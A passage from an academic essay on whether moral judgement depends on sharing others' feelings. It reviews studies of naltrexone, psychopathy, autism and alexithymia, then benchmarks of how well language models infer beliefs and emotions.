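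In the scanner, participants either received a shock or saw a picture of another person who was supposedly receiving one. They rated how painful their own shocks were, how painful the other person's shocks were for that person, and how unpleasant it felt to them when the other person was shocked. De Vignemont and Jacob similarly separate believing that someone is in pain from being aware of her pain through empathy in *What Is It like to Feel Another's Pain?*

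Braunstein and colleagues predicted that all three ratings would rise because naltrexone blocks the body's own pain relief, but all three fell. They report each change as an effect size, d, the average change divided by how much the change varied from person to person.

| Rating | Effect of naltrexone (d) | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Participant's own pain | −0.43 | Yes |
| Unpleasantness of witnessing the other's pain | −0.36 | Yes |
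| Estimate of the other's pain | −0.21 | No |

We cannot conclude from these results that naltrexone weakens the shared feeling but leaves the estimate intact, which would support the view that Joan can judge Ruth's suffering without sharing it. Suppose one coin lands heads 61 times in 100 tosses and another 57 times. Only the first result differs significantly from what we would expect of a fair coin, but the two results give us almost no reason to think that the coins differ from each other. To show that naltrexone affects feelings and estimates differently, the researchers would have to compare the two changes directly, and they do not report such a test.

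The changes could easily be the same size. By a rough calculation from the reported figures, the data are compatible with an effect of about −0.7 to just below zero on unpleasantness, and of about −0.5 to 0.1 on estimates. The experiment had an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.43 and would usually have missed one of 0.21.

Some results even suggest that participants' estimates of the other person's pain fell along with their own pain. When Braunstein and colleagues analysed the ratings of both people's pain together, naltrexone lowered the ratings of painful shocks, and it did not lower participants' ratings of their own pain significantly more than their ratings of the other person's. In an exploratory analysis, changes in participants' own pain accounted statistically for the drug's effects on both unpleasantness and estimates, though Braunstein and colleagues advise caution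 about this result.

They also argue that naltrexone cannot simply have made participants drowsy or dulled all their reactions, because that would also have lowered their estimates of the other person's pain. But this argument works only if the estimates stayed the same, which the experiment did not establish.

It is unclear why naltrexone reduced pain. It made no significant difference to how long participants took to feel pain in cold water or how long they could bear it, and in earlier studies it sometimes raised pain, sometimes lowered it and sometimes did neither. The scans might have helped to explain this, but they showed no meaningful activity, probably because of a fault in synchronising the scanner. This left only the ratings, in which participants' own pain and the unpleasantness they felt at another's pain fell together. That supports the idea of a common opioid mechanism, but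 the effects were small and in the opposite direction to that predicted.

Results from several drugs strengthen the case for separating feeling from estimating. Braunstein and colleagues mention blinded studies in which psilocybin, LSD, MDMA and alcohol changed people's emotional responses to others but not their understanding of them, with one exception for LSD. But to support the separation, each study would need to have been large enough to detect a change in understanding.

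The estimates in the naltrexone experiment were also easy to make. A red arrow meant the other person would get a painful shock and a green arrow meant a harmless one, and participants then saw a picture of a pained or relaxed face. They did not have to judge how much an event hurt from the event alone, as Danziger's patients did when their estimates differed from other people's.

### From pain ratings to moral verdicts

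These researchers asked participants only to estimate pain or say how they felt about it, not whether anyone had acted wrongly. The gymnast fell by accident, and the people in Hartmann's pictures had hurt themselves.

Underestimating someone's pain affects the moral verdict only in some cases. Suppose a footballer deliberately stamps on an opponent's ankle. Someone born unable to feel pain might rate the pain at 4 where most people would say 7, but would still have every reason to call the act wrong. If the coach then wants to send the injured player back on, the difference between 4 and 7 may decide whether that is acceptable. The person who cannot feel pain might judge the coach's decision wrongly, even while agreeing with everyone else about how much pain it is acceptable to make someone play through.

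Researchers could test this by asking patients to judge both kinds of case and telling half of them how much the ankle hurt. If the patients who were told gave the same verdicts as other people, their inability to feel pain would matter only because it deprived them of information. If they still objected less than other people to sending the player back on, then feeling pain would contribute something to moral judgement besides a better estimate of how much someone hurts.

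Braunstein and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by Hartmann and others in which a placebo painkiller made people less willing to take on a burden to reduce another person's pain. The participants might have helped less because they thought the other person was in less pain, or because they cared less about the same amount of pain.

Danziger thinks everyone resembles his patients to some degree. In Le Quotidien du Médecin's *COMMENT peut –on comprendre une douleur que l'on a jamais éprouvée ?*, he says we are all more or less insensitive to other people's pain, especially when we see no injury or facial expression. People with chronic pain often show neither. Their doctors have to use imagination and abstract thought to take the pain seriously, and Danziger warns that denying it is much more comfortable for the observer.

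## Moral judgement in psychopathy, autism and alexithymia

Danziger's patients judged how much a fall or a dentist's drill would hurt, not whether anyone had acted wrongly. Researchers have asked for moral judgements from three other groups, whose empathy seems unusual. Psychopathic people are callous and manipulative and feel little remorse. Autistic people often find it hard to tell what others think or feel. People with alexithymia have trouble identifying and describing their own emotions.

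If moral judgement depends on affective sharing, people who share few of others' feelings should judge differently from everyone else. If they judge alike, affective sharing seems unnecessary. People with psychopathy, autism or alexithymia provide weaker evidence either way, because none of these groups differs from other people only in lacking affective sharing.

Clinicians usually assess psychopathy with the revised Psychopathy Checklist, described in *Rational, emotional, or both* (Hauser, Neumann and colleagues, 2021). A rater interviews the person, reads their files and scores 20 items from 0 to 2. Lack of empathy is one item, worth at most 2 of the 40 points. It belongs to the "affective facet", along with shallow emotions, lack of remorse and failure to accept responsibility. The other three facets cover such things as superficial charm, impulsiveness and juvenile delinquency, so two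 people with the same total may have little in common. The traits also vary by degree in the general population. Many studies compare students who score higher with students who score lower, and these studies may include no one who is a psychopath in the clinical sense.

Autism varies by degree too, and some autistic people find other people's distress overwhelming. Alexithymia can include a reduced capacity to feel emotion, so someone who has it and does not share Ruth's grief may be just as cut off from his own grief.

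### Pyjamas in a restaurant

The moral/conventional task tests whether people think some acts are wrong whatever an authority says. *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care* (Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser, 2010) gives the examples of wearing pyjamas to a restaurant and hitting a waiter there. Researchers ask whether each act would still be wrong if the person in charge allowed it. They often also ask how serious it is and whether it would be wrong elsewhere. *Psychopaths and blame* (Levy, 2014) reports that even three-year-olds think talking in class is fine if the teacher permits it, but that hitting is wrong even with permission.

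In 1995, the psychologist James Blair gave the task to a small group of psychopaths, who did not reliably draw the distinction. According to Levy, they tended to say that every transgression was wrong no matter who allowed it. They may have been trying to seem reformed. A popular explanation for their results is that psychopaths do not empathise with victims, and so do not see that the waiter's pain is a reason not to hit him even if the manager allows it. But this would lead to the opposite mistake, because someone who missed that reason should treat the punch like the pyjamas and accept it if the manager does.

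Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl designed a version that makes this strategy harder to use. In *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs* (2012), they had 109 prisoners choose between the two categories. The prisoners' total psychopathy scores did not predict how well they did, but IQ and some components of psychopathy, including the affective facet, were related to performance. The researchers conclude that there is too little evidence to say that psychopaths cannot know what is morally wrong.

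This result concerns only verdicts. A prisoner could sort the acts correctly by remembering which ones other people call morally wrong, as the colour-blind man sorts cloth with an instrument. He might also give little weight to the wrongs he recognises. In *Disparities in the moral intuitions of criminal offenders*, Aharoni, Antonenko and Kiehl (2011) asked 222 offenders how strongly they supported five kinds of moral value. Offenders who were more psychopathic gave weaker support to preventing harm and to fairness, but not to the other three, which include respect for authority.

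Critics doubt that the task separates moral rules from other rules. Daniel Kelly and colleagues (2007) asked about harmful acts that an authority had approved or that were once customary, such as whipping a sailor, and found that some people's objections depended on authority or custom. Kauppinen thinks such criticisms misunderstand what independence from authority means, though he adds that this independence may not be the only mark of a moral rule. We also think that people who break moral rules deserve blame and ought to feel guilty. An offender could say that hitting the waiter is wrong whatever the manager thinks, without seeing why anyone should feel guilty.

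The task is also difficult to use as a test of empathy because its moral and conventional examples differ in many ways besides the victim's distress, as Cardinale and Marsh (2015) point out in *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm*. Someone can distinguish punching a waiter from wearing pyjamas without thinking about how the waiter feels.

### Sacrificing one person to save others

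Other researchers use dilemmas in which harming one person would save several. In the best known, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it to a track where it will kill one. In another version, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large man off a footbridge into its path. Most people would divert the trolley but not push the man. Psychologists call the choice to sacrifice one person "utilitarian". According to an influential theory by Joshua Greene and colleagues, people reject pushing because the thought of it upsets them, and those who feel less upset are more likely to choose the option that saves more lives.

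This predicts that psychopathic people will push more readily, and some evidence supports it. In *The mismeasure of morals* (2011), Daniel Bartels and David Pizarro found that people who endorsed more utilitarian solutions scored higher on measures of psychopathy, Machiavellianism and finding life meaningless. But Cima and colleagues gave 21 dilemmas to 14 psychopathic offenders, 23 other offenders and 35 men with no convictions, and found no significant difference between the groups. All three were less willing to cause harm in "personal" cases like the footbridge than in impersonal ones.

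Cima and colleagues conclude that emotional processes are not causally necessary for judging moral dilemmas. The psychopaths in their study seemed to have blunted emotions, since a stressful test did not significantly raise their cortisol levels, as it did in the other men. But people with blunted emotions still feel some emotion, and a group of 14 is too small to rule out a moderate difference in moral judgement. In 11 of the personal dilemmas, the harm would benefit other people. The psychopaths were more willing than the other groups to cause it in eight of these, by 20 to 40 percentage points in four of them, though answers varied too much for this to be statistically significant.

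*Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) combined the results of many studies. According to Hauser and colleagues' summary, it found only a small relationship between psychopathic traits and unusual moral judgement. This counts against the idea that psychopaths can't tell right from wrong, but the average could also be small because effects in opposite directions cancel each other out.

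It is also unclear what a utilitarian answer reveals about someone. Psychopathic people might push the man because they care less than others about harming him, or because they care more about saving lives. Gawronski and Ng (2024), in *Beyond Trolleyology*, think the first explanation more likely. The standard dilemmas cannot distinguish the two, so Gawronski and his colleagues vary the dilemmas and estimate three quantities: a person's sensitivity to consequences (C), sensitivity to moral norms (N), and general preference for doing nothing (I).

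In one of their dilemmas, a hospital director can stop a virus from spreading by giving an infected student a drug that will kill her. If the virus is deadly to children and old people, the benefits outweigh the harm. The probability that someone will give the drug is then

C + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I)

With probability C, the person follows the consequences and gives it. Otherwise, with probability N, she follows the norm against killing and refuses. If neither consequences nor norms decide the matter, she gives the drug unless she prefers to do nothing. If the virus causes only stomach cramps, the consequences favour refusing, and the first term disappears:

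(1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I)

Suppose Anna has a C of 0.6 and an N of 0.5, while Ben has a C of 0.4 and an N of 0. Both have an I of 0.5. In the standard dilemma, where the virus is deadly, each gives the drug with probability 0.7, so they look equally utilitarian even though Ben is less sensitive than Anna to both norms and consequences. Their judgements differ when the virus causes only cramps, because Anna then gives the drug with probability 0.1 and Ben with probability 0.3.

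People may also answer differently when asked what they would do than when asked what is acceptable. Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues (2013), in *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, asked 102 French students both questions about each of ten dilemmas. For every ten extra points on a scale of callous and manipulative traits, the odds that a student said they would sacrifice someone rose by about half, while the odds of calling the sacrifice acceptable hardly changed. As with the naltrexone ratings, though, a significant result for one question and a non-significant result for the other do not show that the two effects differ.

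In half of the dilemmas, the potential victim was a relative, such as a cousin working on the other railway track. This reduced the odds that students said they would sacrifice the person by about two-thirds, but had no significant effect on whether they called the sacrifice acceptable. Ordinary people, too, are less partial when they judge what is acceptable than when they say what they would do, much as Hume thought. This supports treating verdicts and readiness to act separately, although students' answers about a train are a poor guide to how they would act.

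Tassy and colleagues think earlier studies may have disagreed because they worded the question differently. They list Cima's study among those that asked about morality and found no effect of psychopathy. But Cima and colleagues report asking "Would you X?", so wording does not explain their result.

Hauser and colleagues asked 60 German offenders how acceptable each sacrifice was and how likely they would be to make it. Total psychopathy scores were unrelated to the answers, but offenders with more of the interpersonal traits, such as charm and deceitfulness, were more willing to sacrifice someone. Those with more of the affective traits, including lack of empathy, were less willing and found it less acceptable. This second result is the opposite of what Greene's theory suggests. Perhaps someone who cares about nobody also has no reason to save the five. But Hauser and colleagues fitted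 17 statistical models to data from 60 men, so chance may have produced some of these patterns.

### Fear and accidents

Most people have heard since childhood that they must not injure others, and can condemn an injury without thinking about the victim's feelings. Cardinale and Marsh therefore separated injury from fear. They wrote eight scenarios, each in four versions. In one scenario, a stranger in a park laughs at you and you throw a rock at him. In two versions, the rock misses him by an inch. He sees it coming, flinches and cries out in one, and in the other it passes from behind and he never notices. In the other two versions, the rock knocks him unconscious, and he sees it coming in only one of them.

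Cardinale and Marsh gave scenarios of this kind to 39 people, mostly students, and then to another 51. Participants who scored in the lower half for psychopathic traits thought it worse to frighten someone than to leave him unhurt and unaware. Those in the upper half did not judge the two significantly differently. The upper half also tended to be more lenient about everything. After Cardinale and Marsh allowed for this, the groups did not differ in how they judged injuries, but they did differ in how they judged frightening someone without injuring him. That difference was significant in the first experiment and just short of significant in the second.

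Both groups said the victims were frightened and rated their fear about equally. They seem to have had the same information about the victims and reached different verdicts, as Joan and the rival who wants Ruth's job might. But the evidence is fragile, because the difference in verdicts appeared only when Cardinale and Marsh divided participants into halves, not when they tested whether verdicts changed steadily as psychopathic traits increased. The scenarios also stated the victims' reactions, so they did not test whether participants would have recognised the fear themselves.

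Recognising that someone is afraid also differs from knowing how bad the fear is for him. Cardinale and Marsh quote an imprisoned psychopath who understood that his victims were frightened but added, "I've been frightened myself, and it wasn't unpleasant." He may have used his own reaction as a model of theirs, as Paul does when he assumes that Ruth likes to keep busy. In a separate experiment with 40 people, Cardinale and Marsh found that participants with more psychopathic traits judged it more acceptable to make threats like "You better watch your back". Participants' answers about how such threats would make them feel statistically accounted for part of this association. If fear bothers psychopaths less, simulation will mislead them about how bad it is for others, and they would do better to rely on what frightened people tell them.

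Young, Koenigs and colleagues (2012) asked 20 psychopathic offenders and 25 other offenders to judge accidental harms. In a typical story of this kind, a woman puts white powder in a friend's coffee, thinking it is sugar, but it is poison. The psychopathic offenders judged such accidents more permissible, but the groups did not differ over deliberate harm or failed attempts to harm. Young and colleagues suggest that psychopaths do not appreciate what the harm is like for the victim, so they judge the woman only by her innocent intention.

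This difference in verdict may not reflect a mistake. If the woman could not have known that the powder was poison, many philosophers would say she did nothing wrong. People who feel the friend's suffering more strongly may blame her unfairly.

### Kennett and McGeer on autism

A 2011 study by Joseph Moran, Liane Young and colleagues found the reverse pattern in autistic adults, who judged accidental harm more harshly than other adults did. Non-autistic participants thought accidents less wrong than failed attempts to harm, but the autistic group did not reliably rate the two differently. The autistic participants could recognise a character's false belief when tested, but they seem to have given such beliefs less weight when they judged what a character had done. The results suggest a difference in how they use theory of mind and give no sign that they were indifferent to the victim's harm.

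In the same year, Tiziana Zalla and colleagues gave autistic adults a version of the moral/conventional task. The participants distinguished moral from conventional violations, but mentioned the victim's welfare less often when justifying their answers. They also considered disgusting acts about as serious as harmful ones. So their verdicts about authority resembled other people's more than their reasons did. However, explaining a judgement to a researcher is also a social task, and someone may have a reason without stating it.

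The philosopher Jeanette Kennett argued in 2002 that moral agency does not depend on empathy, using autistic people as evidence. Many of them find it hard to see things from another's point of view, yet care about doing right and work hard to find out what it requires. Psychopaths often understand people well enough to deceive them, but lack this conscientiousness. Kennett concludes that people are moral agents because they can be moved by the thought that there is a reason to act, a view closer to Kant's than to Hume's.

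Victoria McGeer replied that this conscientiousness has an emotional source of its own. She suggests that many autistic people have a strong need for order and care about rules because they bring order to a confusing social world. In her view, moral agency can grow from several kinds of concern, including for other people, for one's place in a group, and for order in the world as a whole. If she is right, Kennett's examples are evidence against the claim that empathy is the only source of morality, but not against the claim that morality depends on feeling.

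Kennett's and McGeer's accounts are hard to tell apart from behaviour alone. Suppose an autistic colleague refuses to give Ruth the report because the handbook forbids it. Kennett would say he sees the rule as a reason, and McGeer would say breaking it would upset him. A better test is whether he would give up the rule if someone showed him it was unfair to Ruth. He might keep it out of a need for order, but we should expect him to give it up if he responds to reasons or cares about Ruth.

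Both philosophers also assume that autistic people lack empathy, which is doubtful. Someone who has difficulty working out that Ruth is sad can still be sad for her once told. If many autistic people share feelings and feel concern when they know what is troubling someone, their moral conduct does not show that people can act morally without shared feeling or concern.

Damian Milton, an autistic sociologist, disputes the deficit more directly. In 2012 he described a "double empathy problem", in which people with very different ways of experiencing the world find it hard to understand each other. Non-autistic people also misread autistic people, but only the autistic person's mistakes count as a symptom. Suppose Sam, who is autistic, has lost his mother and spends every lunch hour sorting old train timetables. Paul sees no sadness in Sam's face and feels none himself. Joan will also misjudge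 Sam if she applies what she has learned from people like Ruth, though she could learn how he grieves by asking him. Laboratory tests of empathy have the same problem if their pictures and stories show only non-autistic people and their answer keys rely on non-autistic judges.

### People who cannot name their feelings

Patil and Silani (2014), in *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia*, gave sacrificial dilemmas to people with different degrees of alexithymia. Those with more of it endorsed more utilitarian solutions in personal cases such as the footbridge, and lower concern for the victim statistically explained the link. Patil and Silani emphasise that people can reach such answers by two routes. One person may push the man off the bridge because they feel little for him, while another may feel strongly for him but push him after thinking about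 the numbers and deciding that five lives matter more.

Concern is hard to measure in people with alexithymia because psychologists usually measure it by asking people to describe their own feelings, which they are bad at identifying. A low score may mean that someone feels little concern, or feels it without recognising it.

Gleichgerrcht and Young (2013), in *Low Levels of Empathic Concern Predict Utilitarian Moral Judgment*, found that concern in particular was the part of people's emotional response related to their answers to moral dilemmas. Participants who gave utilitarian answers reported less of it. This suggests that caring about the victim matters more here than sharing his pain. But people who say they would push a man off a bridge may also be reluctant to describe themselves as tender, so the correlation does not show that low concern caused their answers.

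Alexithymia is common among autistic people, and Geoffrey Bird and others have proposed that it, rather than autism, causes many of the emotional difficulties attributed to autism. If so, a researcher who compares autistic with non-autistic people without measuring alexithymia may attribute its effects to autism. *Divergent roles of autistic and alexithymic traits in utilitarian moral judgments*, a 2016 study by Patil and others, found that autistic adults gave much the same answers to sacrificial dilemmas as other adults. However, autistic traits were associated with fewer utilitarian answers, apparently because of greater personal distress, while alexithymic traits were associated with more, because of lower concern for others.

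The autistic adults' ordinary verdicts may therefore have come from two unusual tendencies that cancelled each other out, which no one could tell from the verdicts alone. The study also shows that strong feeling does not always mean strong concern, since a person may refuse to push the man mainly because she could not bear to do it.

### What might be missing

These studies give little support to the claim that affective sharing is necessary for moral judgement. People with weak empathy mostly condemn the same acts as other people do, and where they differ, researchers have seldom measured sharing separately from other factors. A defender of the claim could reply that psychopaths still share a little, or that they learned their rules from people who shared more. Either reply may be true, but a defender who makes it gives up the claim that each judgement needs its own shared feeling.

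Lack of concern fits more of the evidence. It would explain why Cardinale and Marsh's higher scorers agreed that the victims were afraid but did not count that fear against the act, and Gleichgerrcht and Young found it among people who gave utilitarian answers. Someone who does not care about the man on the bridge is unlikely to mention him as a reason, which would also help to explain why people with psychopathic traits use fewer empathic terms when they justify such answers, a finding that Patil and Silani cite.

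But psychopaths lack more than concern for others. Cardinale and Marsh review evidence that they feel less fear when they expect pain themselves and are worse at learning to avoid punishment, although they do find pain unpleasant when it comes. A general weakness of emotion could explain both these findings and how they treat other people. That explanation would fit Prinz's theory, in which moral judgement requires emotions such as anger and guilt but not empathy.

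Kennett would point out that psychopaths neglect their own future too, which looks like a failure to respond to reasons. Hauser and colleagues mention an experiment in which psychopathic people felt regret over a bad choice, as others do, but did not use it to avoid further regret. This result counts against the view that they simply feel too little. It fits Kennett's view, but also the view that they pay attention only to what they are trying to do at the moment.

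Some evidence for this last possibility concerns what people notice. According to Hauser and colleagues, psychopathic people do about as well as others when explicitly asked to take someone's perspective, and considerably worse when they are not. They also show more of the usual brain response to another's feelings when told to empathise. In nearly all studies of their moral judgement, researchers ask them directly whether an act is acceptable or what they would do. These questions direct their attention to the victim, a prompt they don't get when they are threatening someone in the street.

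## How well artificial systems infer feelings and judge harm

No one has settled whether large language models have any feelings. Developers train these systems to predict the next word in a vast amount of text, then to answer questions and follow instructions. Nobody designed them to catch other people's moods. If such a system can tell that Ruth is probably suffering although she says "I'm fine", and that it would be wrong to give her the report, that is some evidence that a judge can reach these conclusions by inference.

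The strength of this evidence depends on whether models have feelings, which is unsettled. A model without feelings would be a purer case than Nadia, who has never suffered but has presumably enjoyed things. If models do have feelings, their success is weaker evidence, though a model would share Ruth's grief only if it felt something like grief because she did. Accuracy tests cannot settle whether models have feelings, but they do show how far inference from text can go and where it fails.

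### Hidden objects and labelled boxes

Researchers first tested whether artificial systems could infer beliefs, which are easier to score than feelings. In the best-known test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to a box. To say where Sally will look for it, one has to realise that she has a false belief, which children begin to do at about age four. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) reports that early work by Michal Kosinski suggested language models were acquiring this ability. In 2023, Tomer Ullman changed the stories in ways that would hardly confuse a human reader, and OpenAI's GPT-3 began to fail. A year later, James Strachan and colleagues gave theory-of-mind tests to newer models and to people, and *Heartificial Intelligence* (Williams and Rosman, 2025) cites the results as evidence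 of "advanced theory of mind".

Models' training text may now include both the published tests and Ullman's changes, so de Haan and colleagues wrote new stories on the same principles. In one, Jake puts toys in a shoe box, closes it and labels it "nike shoes" himself. Anthropic's Claude, with step-by-step reasoning switched off, answered that Jake believes the box contains shoes. When the researchers asked why, it changed its answer to toys. On the 14 new questions, Claude averaged 0.71 out of 1 with reasoning on and 0.50 with it off. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, averaged 0.68.

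Every model failed on one kind of change. In one example, Adu leaves a flower on a chest and goes to school. While he is out, Lin moves it onto a suitcase. Claude called this a "classic false belief task" and answered that Adu would look on the chest. The researchers marked this wrong, presumably because Adu would see the flower on the suitcase as he walked in. They suggest that such changes are trivial only for someone who can picture the scene.

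They conclude that reasoning makes models more reliable at finding the right answer but does not give them a new kind of theory of mind. However, *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) reports that longer reasoning tends to accompany failure on such tasks, and that limiting its length improves the results. It also found that models without built-in reasoning did better when prompted to think step by step, so a limited amount of reasoning may help.

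### What Mary will do about the mould

In these tests, researchers mostly ask what someone believes. Joan has to work out what Ruth believes and then use that to predict how Ruth will react and to judge what the manager has done.

*SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tested these steps separately. In one story, Mary picks up a can of Pringles with mouldy crisps inside in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The researchers asked models whether Mary is likely to know about the mould, and whether she will pay for the can or report it. They then told the models that she paid, and asked whether that was reasonable. Three human annotators approved each of the 1,147 two-sentence stories. The stories avoid words like "notice" and "believe", which would hint that someone's state of mind matters.

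Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would score about 50 per cent. The table gives the percentage of questions that five of the 21 models each answered correctly.

| Model and release date | Whether the character is aware | What the character will do | Whether the action was reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
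| o1-preview (September 2024) | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |

GPT-4o's score of 15.3 per cent is far below chance, so it was not guessing. It seems to have answered from the facts in the story and ignored what the character knew. In another story, a neighbour sees Emily carrying a toolbox, which has a venomous snake hidden inside. GPT-4o predicted that the neighbour would keep a safe distance and call animal control. When Gu and colleagues prompted it to think step by step, it reasoned at some length about the danger of snakebites and gave the same answer.

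It helped more to show the model its own answer to the awareness question before asking the next one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 67.0 to 96.9 per cent for predicting actions and from 24.9 to 84.1 per cent for judging them. GPT-4o improved too, but still judged only 42.2 per cent of the actions correctly. Without the reminder, Claude was much like John on the subway train, who could have said that the woman with the shopping bags was uncomfortable if anyone had asked him.

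### Whether newer models close the gap

Newer models in the table were not always better. GPT-5 came out 11 months after o1-preview but did worse at both predicting and judging actions. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, October 2026) reports that three small open models show a similar gap between identifying what characters know and predicting what they will do. On the *SimpleToM* stories, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, from July 2024, did the first correctly 99.4 per cent of the time and the second only 28.9 per cent. A reminder raised the second figure to 63.2 per cent, and adding a little extra training raised it to 69.7 per cent.

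Other kinds of help had mixed effects. When Saxena and colleagues showed Llama a related question with its answer, its score for predicting actions rose sharply to 66.0 per cent, but its score for judging them fell from 26.2 to 14.0. Scores also depend on how researchers pose and mark the questions. In Gu and colleagues' study, the same Llama model scored 88.1 per cent for awareness, 38.5 for actions and 54.6 for judgements, so a ten-point difference between studies means little.

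Some researchers now test models by having them influence what others believe. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) gave models goals such as making Liam believe that Ava is in the break room. The models could move people and objects between rooms but could not tell Liam anything. To give him a false belief, a model might let him see Ava in the break room, send him out and then move her. GPT-5 achieved about 80 per cent of its goals and was the only one of six models to beat the 40 people who tried the same tasks. It was about as good at creating false beliefs as at answering questions about them, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, was much better at answering the questions than at creating the beliefs. GPT-5's success varied more than people's did when the story's setting changed, for example from a hospital to a wedding.

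Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, had models play an employee who chooses whether to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The employee earns more by predicting the employer's choice. GPT-4.1, from April 2025, earned an average of 18.5 per round. When prompted to predict the employer's choice before making its own, it earned 27.8, not significantly different from what 67 people earned. Without this prompt, GPT-5 did about as well as people. It did better than people in a version of rock-paper-scissors. However, the opponents in both games were algorithms, and doing well against an algorithm may not require the same skills as understanding a person.

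In both the GPT-4.1 and *SimpleToM* results, a model could work out something about another agent but did not use it until a prompt drew attention to it. Coordination games show that prompts can still matter for a 2026 model. In *Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026), two copies of a model each receive a profession and must pick the same word from a list of four without communicating. Suppose one is a baker and the other is a gardener, and the words are "oven", "rose", "herb" and "house". If each knows the other's profession, "herb" is the natural choice. If only the baker knows both professions, they should both choose "rose", because the gardener has no reason to think of ovens. If neither knows the other's profession, "house" is safest.

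Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro coordinated nearly every time in the first two situations but did poorly in the third unless prompted to consider what its partner knew. Most of the other 13 models did far worse, though nearly all were small. Gemini 3.1 Pro had written the scenarios, which may have given it an advantage. In the most common mistakes Rocca and colleagues describe, models confused what one player knew with what both knew, much as Paul does when he assumes that Ruth likes to keep busy.

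The gap has narrowed for some models on some tasks. GPT-5, for example, acts on beliefs well when a task sets a belief as its goal, but often overlooks them when a story only implies that they matter. The relevance of a colleague's distress is also usually implied, so high scores on direct questions about beliefs are a poor guide to whether a model would take that distress into account.

### Reading between the lines

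To interpret "I'm fine", a model has to work out what the speaker means beyond the literal words, which linguists call pragmatic reasoning. Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, asked whether models use the same internal mechanisms for this as for theory of mind. Across 48 open models, those that did better at one tended to do better at the other (correlation 0.68). Theory-of-mind performance also predicted pragmatic reasoning better than general language ability did.

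The researchers then used a method adapted from brain imaging to compare how strongly each unit in the models responded to stories about false beliefs, intentions or communication and to matched stories that do not require theory of mind. They found "suggestive evidence" that the two abilities share mechanisms. If they do, a model may have something more general than a separate trick for each kind of test. This would not show whether the model feels anything, since it could represent other minds accurately without emotion.

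### Amy's college applications

Gandhi and colleagues, who used Amy's college applications to explain appraisal, tested whether language models understand emotions as people do. The lottery and game-show models of emotion follow steps that researchers wrote out, whereas a language model has to learn the connections between situations and emotions from text. Gandhi and colleagues began with a template in which an outcome and two appraisals of it lead to an emotion. A language model then filled in the details for 20 background stories. In Amy's story, the researchers could vary which college she wanted to attend, whether she thought she could influence the decision and which college accepted her.

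The researchers produced 1,280 questions by leaving out one part of each story at a time. Some ask what Amy feels, given her wishes and the outcome. Others give her feeling and ask what must have happened or what she had wanted. Half of the questions also show a computer-generated face. The researchers collected answers from 567 people, about 20 for each question, and counted a model as correct when it chose the most common human answer. They tested GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023), Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) and Gemini 1.5 Pro (2024).

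Claude agreed with the majority about emotions like Amy's 62 per cent of the time. Individual people agreed with the majority of the others 64 per cent of the time, and choosing at random among the four options would give 25 per cent. Claude did better than individuals at inferring whether a character felt in control (87 per cent against 73) and worse at inferring whether an outcome was safe for the character (61 per cent against 70). Reasoning step by step raised the models' agreement by about seven percentage points on average. Faces generally helped with inferring emotions, but they lowered Claude's agreement on questions about outcomes in stories like Amy's from 87 to 73 per cent.

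The stories state what Amy wants, which makes the task easier than Joan's, since nobody has told Joan whether Ruth would rather be busy. The *SimpleToM* results suggest that this difference could matter a great deal, because models did much worse when they had to consider a character's state of mind without being told to.

Williams and Rosman tested 11 models between June and November 2024 with instruments that psychologists use on people. In one, the test-taker chooses the emotion that a situation would cause. GPT-4o scored 0.80 out of 1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.73 and Gemini 1.5 Pro 0.71, compared with an average of 0.71 for 118 psychology students. All three models also gave perfect explanations of white lies, double bluffs and similar behaviour in short stories. But the highest-scoring human group in that comparison was British eight-year-olds, so the result does not show that the models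 surpass adults.

GPT-4o did about as well on pictures of eyes as on written situations, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro did much worse on the pictures. GPT-4o averaged 0.83, not significantly different from the 0.67 averaged by students in Milan, while Claude averaged 0.40. Gemini identified anger more often than the students did but recognised happiness only 6 per cent of the time.

### A questionnaire about feelings

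Williams and Rosman also gave the models the Toronto Empathy Questionnaire, which asks people how often they react emotionally to others. Out of a possible 64, GPT-4o scored 14, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 12.5 and Gemini 1.5 Pro 12. Psychology students average about 44.5. Williams and Rosman conclude that models are strong in cognitive empathy and weak in affective empathy, and suggest that this would let the models offer emotional support without fatigue or bias.

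The scores do not support a conclusion about affective empathy. Psychologists can use such a questionnaire on people because people have feelings, usually have some idea what these are, and mostly try to describe them. It can still fail, as it may for people with alexithymia. All of these assumptions are in doubt for a language model. The researchers told the models to answer as if they were assessing their own emotional experiences, and the models produced text that fitted the instruction. That text depends on their training, including any training in how to answer questions about themselves.

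The low scores are also strange in themselves. Half of the 16 items describe a lack of empathy, such as being undisturbed by other people's misfortunes, and the standard scoring reverses them. Answering "never" to everything would therefore give a score of 32. Five of the models scored 0, which would require answering "always" to every item that describes a lack of empathy. More likely, some models refused to answer or gave answers that did not fit the scoring.

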